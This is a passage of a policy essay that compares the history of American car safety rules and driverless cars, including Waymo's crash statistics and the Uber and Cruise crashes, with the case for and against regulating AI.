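These totals also include improvements that carmakers made voluntarily. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019. But Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attribute only 63% of the benefits, measured in money, to the rules. If the same share applies to deaths, the rules prevented about 540,000 of them. That is still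 a large number, though it relies on an agency's evaluation of its own work.

### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" that the standards had not reduced road deaths overall. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman used data from before regulation to predict death rates without it, and found that the actual rates were about the same as his predictions. He suggested that people who feel safer drive faster or less carefully. Some of his figures indicated that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being hit.

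Kahane's method could miss much of this effect. A study of how often belts save people in a given kind of crash won't count extra crashes that happen because belted drivers take more risks.

Kahane's results also suggest a simpler reason for Peltzman's finding. Peltzman's data ended in 1972. If vehicle improvements had cut the risk by less than 10% even by 1975, the effect he was looking for was much smaller than the engineers had predicted, and he could easily have missed it in years when the number of young drivers was growing fast.

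Most later studies found that drivers offset at most part of the safety gain. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found signs that drivers responded as Peltzman expected, but that the devices saved many more lives than were lost to this response. In a 2003 study of state seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had claimed, and saw no significant sign that belted drivers became more careless. The clearest support for Peltzman comes from stock-car racing, where Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. But racing drivers have much more to gain from taking risks than commuters do.

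The objection may matter more for AI, because a company that buys a model with good safeguards may deliberately decide that it needs fewer people to check the output, whereas a driver rarely thinks about the steering column.

### Innovation and cost

Opponents of the 1966 Act feared that it would hold back the car. According to a summary posted by the legal historian Karen Tani, the historian Lee Vinsel argues in *Moving Violations* that regulation instead fostered innovation by bringing together communities of scientific and technical experts.

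The best example is probably air pollution. In 1970 Congress required a 90% cut in some exhaust gases within about five years, although carmakers said they didn't know how to do it. They missed the original deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. Engineers then developed better sensors and computer controls to make the converters work well.

Crash safety fits Vinsel's argument less well. The agency set up under the 1966 Act was supposed to push carmakers beyond existing technology, but Mashaw and Harfst found that it had largely given this up by the mid-1980s, after losing important cases in court, and turned to recalling defective cars. When it returned to writing rules, it mostly required all carmakers to fit technology that some already used, which saves lives by spreading good inventions but doesn't cause new ones.

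Rules also cost money. Simons and colleagues put the total cost of the safety features at about $1.05 trillion over 52 years, including the extra fuel needed to carry their weight. In 2019 the cost was $38 billion, or roughly $2,200 for each new vehicle. The rules accounted for $586 billion of the total. They prevented medical bills, lost work and other economic losses worth nearly four times that amount, before putting any value on life.

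This is a strong reply to the complaint about cost but only a partial one to the complaint about innovation, because nobody can count the designs that engineers abandoned. Rules can also do direct harm. In the 1990s airbags killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived, partly because the bags had to inflate hard enough to protect an unbelted man. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate Should Pass on Joan Claybrook’s Advice and Pass AV START Act* blames the regulators who campaigned for airbags. They deserve some of the blame, although airbags have saved far more people than they killed, and the agency later changed its tests. Even the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, which criticises the traditional system, accepts that some car rules reduced deaths in important ways.

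Copying those rules for AI would be difficult for the same reason as copying aircraft certification. A car that passes a crash test should also withstand a slower crash, but a good score on an AI benchmark doesn't guarantee that the system will handle easier tasks, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out. The 1966 Act could require results because researchers had spent more than twenty years learning what to measure.

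### Bystanders, habits and visible deaths

Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) covers British motoring after the Red Flag Act and argues that AI regulators should listen to people harmed by technologies they didn't choose. Britain abolished its general speed limit for cars in 1931. In 1934, when barely one household in ten owned a car, more than 7,000 people died on the roads, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit in towns followed in 1935, and deaths fell by more than 10% in a year.

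The speed limit doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Britain also introduced compulsory driving tests in 1935 and was adding marked pedestrian crossings. The repeal of the old limit had no obvious effect either, since about 7,300 people had died in 1930, when that limit was still in force but widely ignored. Still, the post is right about who was harmed by other people's speed.

This is the best argument for regulating AI early, but the 1966 Act is a poor example of it. About 99% of the lives in Kahane's total belonged to people inside cars and light trucks. Buyers have some reason to pay for a seat belt, but none to pay for a softer bonnet that might save a stranger. Since 2005, European rules have covered the danger that car fronts pose to pedestrians, while American regulators did not propose a comparable standard until 2024. Cars still kill more than 7,000 American pedestrians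 a year. An AI law modelled on the 1966 Act could therefore make products safer for their users but do little for people targeted by fraudsters using cloned voices.

Delay also mattered more for streets than for cars. Carmakers could add seat belts to the next year's models, and most of the old cars were gone within about twenty years. Cities rebuilt themselves around the car in the four decades after 1930, and much of what they built remains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the same problem with the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a student's experimental program spread out of control and infected 5–10% of all connected machines in a day. Many of the weaknesses remained because so much already depended on the original design.

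For AI, this suggests that lawmakers have the least time to act on decisions that are hard to reverse. A developer can change a model that it runs on its own computers for every customer at once, so a late rule about such models would take effect much faster than the rules of 1968 did. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and it would be hard to take AI agents off running payments or power grids once the staff who used to do the work have left.

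Car deaths were as visible in 1922, when children marched through New York, as they were when politicians acted in 1966. For forty years, people took them as proof that drivers and pedestrians were careless. Crash researchers changed that view by showing what had killed people, and the GM scandal then got the public's attention. This history counts against the claim, sometimes made by supporters of early rules, that politicians acted because the deaths were so visible. A thousand AI failures could lead to the wrong law, or to none, if nobody has worked out what caused them. Governments can pay for that research now, as private donors and the Army paid for Cornell's, without first agreeing on what the law should say.

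## Driverless cars and the cost of delay

Supporters of the 1966 Act said that people were dying for lack of safety rules, while some opponents of AI regulation now say that people are dying because of too much caution about driverless cars. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people die during each year of delay in crashes that driverless cars would have avoided.

Driverless cars are a closer comparison than the others because they are themselves a kind of AI. Much of their software learns from data, and they operate among strangers who never agreed to the risk. The companies made forecasts with specific dates, people have died, and since 2021 a federal order has required operators to report crashes. The main difference from a chatbot is that a driverless car does only one job, so people mostly agree on what counts as a failure.

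### Forecasts and fleets

| Forecaster | Forecast or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence | Google's project, renamed Waymo, first opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in one city |
| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars for ride-hailing in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closed in 2022 |
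| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production | Between 4,000 and 4,500 cars of all kinds in October 2026 |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's service began in 2025, with an employee in each car |

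Tesla's cars had driven only 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026, according to Electrek. Waymo is far ahead. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, reports that it operates in 15 American metropolitan areas, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that it wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. If Waymo has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 as planned, it will reach its 2018 figure about five years late.

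By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Americans together drive that far in about 45 minutes, so driverless cars are still early in their adoption. The forecasters were right that the machine could work, but they expected it to matter five or ten years too early.

### From a demonstration to a service

In October 2015, Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. Waymo's limited service in Austin didn't start until 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), although anyone who saw Mahan's ride could reasonably have thought the problem was nearly solved.

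A short ride shows very little about how safe a driverless car is. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles has a 98% chance of finishing a 20-mile demonstration without one. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a police-reported crash about once every 250,000 miles. If each of the car's mistakes caused such a crash, it would crash 250 times as often as a human driver, but nearly every demonstration would still impress its passengers.

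The remaining mistakes come from a large number of situations that are each rare. More than nine in ten drivers will never meet a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles, but a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will meet it every few weeks. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, the requests piled up, and cars stopped in the road. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

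In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless car would have to drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a driverless car has the same fatality rate F, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/F, or 275 million miles. A car that drives that far without a death is therefore very probably at least as safe as a human driver.

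Real cars will have some deaths, and then the test takes much longer.

| Outcome | Miles with no failures, to show a rate no worse than people's | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column is based on 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. At the time, Google had 55 cars, which had covered 1.3 million miles in six years with test drivers aboard.

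A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to detect. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it, roughly twice what Waymo has driven so far.

### Waymo's crash rate

The best independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Companies had to report even tiny bumps that a human driver would ignore, so the researchers read the account of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (margin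 of error 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Waymo's own researchers published a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covering 56.7 million miles. Its main results, according to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* (Harvey, 2025), were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than with human drivers. Waymo has since extended the method to all 271.3 million miles. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, or about three of these most serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

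The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the estimate of the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that people would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's estimate is higher partly because it adds crashes that people never report and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time. Both adjustments are reasonable. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about a tenth of its human estimate, and about half of even the lower one.

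Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. In the IIHS data, nearly half of the driverless Waymos in police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars doesn't explain much, though, since an insurance study that Waymo cites found that Waymos had 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with recent models.

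Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer of them than human drivers are. At the human rate in the IIHS data, cars driving as far as Waymo's have would be involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's have been in at least one, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell and was struck by another car. With only six expected, a total of two or three could be due to chance.

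All of this applies only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every operator by comparing the mix of crash types, but that comparison can't show how often any of them crashes.

### Whether Congress cost lives in 2017

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, blame Congress for part of the delay. In 2017 it considered two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, which would have set national rules for driverless cars and limited what states could require of their design. Neither became law. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills wouldn't have saved all of them, but say earlier deployment would have saved many. They call such losses an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can name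 the people a missing technology would have saved.

The harm from delay is real, and safety campaigners often leave it out. But the argument holds only if driverless cars were safe enough in 2017 and federal law was what held them back.

Some of the driverless cars of 2017 were promising and others were poor. An earlier IIHS study found that Google's had crashed 64% less often than human drivers, though with a test driver ready to take over. In March 2018, Uber was struggling to make its cars go 13 miles between interventions by the test driver, while Waymo's had averaged about 5,600 miles in California the year before. One of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian that month, after the fleet had driven roughly three million miles. At the fatality rate of human drivers, the chance of any death over that distance would have been about 3%.

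Federal law was a smaller obstacle than Frazier and Thierer suggest. The safety standards issued under the 1966 Act were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, and a manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. The House bill would have raised that limit to as many as 100,000. But a car that has the usual controls and meets the standards needs no exemption, even if nobody sits at the wheel. Waymo began running such cars near Phoenix in 2017, and its fleet stayed below 2,500 until about 2025. The limit did hurt companies with more radical designs. General Motors cited regulatory uncertainty in 2024 when it dropped a driverless shuttle with no steering wheel.

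Suppose, very optimistically, that the bills had passed and put 100,000 driverless taxis on the road at the start of 2018, more than twenty times Waymo's present fleet. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would have killed about 65 people a year. Taxis that were 80% safer would have saved about 52 of them a year, or some 360 over the seven years. Saving those lives would have been well worthwhile, but they amount to about one in 770 of the deaths that Frazier and Thierer cite.

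The better argument for introducing driverless cars early is that it saves more lives in the long run. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model in which the cars improve as they accumulate miles. In one scenario, they go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000. Starting early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios the researchers tried.

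The model assumes that somebody knows the cars are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Nidhi Kalra, who worked on both projects, says in the later one that there is still no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator who wanted to apply the model in 2017 would have had to guess whether the cars were safe enough, and make the same guess for Waymo and Uber.

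### Elaine Herzberg and the Cruise accident

Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for it to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross its path. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. Engineers had designed it on the assumption that pedestrians use crossings, an idea carmakers had promoted ninety years earlier when they popularised the word "jaywalker".

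Uber relied on a test driver to catch such errors and had recently cut the number of drivers in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that the driver was looking at her phone until about one second before the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of risk as a contributing one. People who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention, and a company that relies on staff to supervise AI agents should expect the same.

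On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as its rules required, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably have known that she was under the car. Cruise's first account to regulators left out the dragging, and California suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash.

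Human drivers kill about 100 Americans a day, so neither accident shows that early deployment kills more people than it saves. But both show that careless deployment can cause delay. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. RAND had warned of such a backlash, so Kalra thought driverless cars should be introduced when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB asked for a federal review of test cars before they use public roads, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019). Such a review could have stopped Uber's tests while allowing Waymo's to continue.

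### Norton's objection

Peter Norton, the historian of the fight over the streets, thinks the car industry is reusing an old sales pitch for driverless cars. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors showed visitors a model of 1960 in which automatic controls kept cars safely apart on fast highways. In his book *Autonorama*, Norton argues that the industry has renewed this promise for each generation, and that the promise distracts people from the harm that car dependence does now. Strong Towns' *Peter Norton*, an introduction to an interview with him, calls driverless cars the wrong answer to a problem people can solve with what they already have.

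The pattern explains the forecasts of 2016 rather well, but it doesn't fit Waymo, which has driven 271 million miles and carries passengers, while General Motors had only a model in 1939. Norton's argument about alternatives has held up better. Britain has about a fifth as many road deaths per person as the United States, and it achieved this without driverless cars, partly because people drive less. Anyone who counts the lives lost by delaying driverless cars should also count those lost by delaying lower speed limits and safer crossings. Waymo is right to reply that a country can do both, but politicians who expect driverless cars to solve the problem may put less effort into other measures.

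### General AI and release to everyone at once

Waymo opened one city at a time and kept its cars off freeways for years, so faulty software would at first have hurt only a few people in one place. An AI company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. If a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it will give 1,000 dangerous answers on the first day.

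One advantage of speed is that the evidence also arrives quickly. By the same arithmetic as the 275 million miles, 300 million uses without a failure would show that the failure rate is probably below one in 100 million. A popular chatbot could reach that total within a day. But this only works if somebody notices the failures, and bad medical advice is much easier to miss than a dented car.

The history of driverless-car forecasts applies only to some uses of AI. Driverless taxis took so long to follow the demonstrations because they were of little use until they almost never failed. A programmer can use a model that is wrong one time in twenty, as long as tests catch the mistakes. The delay in driverless cars is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will soon take over unsupervised work in hospitals or power stations, but it is a poor guide to how soon AI will write most software.

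The argument against delay also requires a known death toll and a machine that measurably reduces it. Some medical uses of AI may eventually meet that standard. Frazier and Thierer extend the argument to more than 1,500 proposed AI measures, on subjects as different as chatbots, pricing and the development of frontier models, but most of these have no such toll to weigh against the risk. RAND's calculations also depend on each crash doing limited harm, which lives saved elsewhere can outweigh. They can't be applied to an irrecoverable failure, because there would be no later decades in which to make up the loss.

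Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. Conflicting state rules can slow a useful product, but the driverless car is a poor example for their case. California began requiring crash reports in 2014, seven years before the federal government did. In December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to get a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and where an Uber test car killed Herzberg 15 months later.
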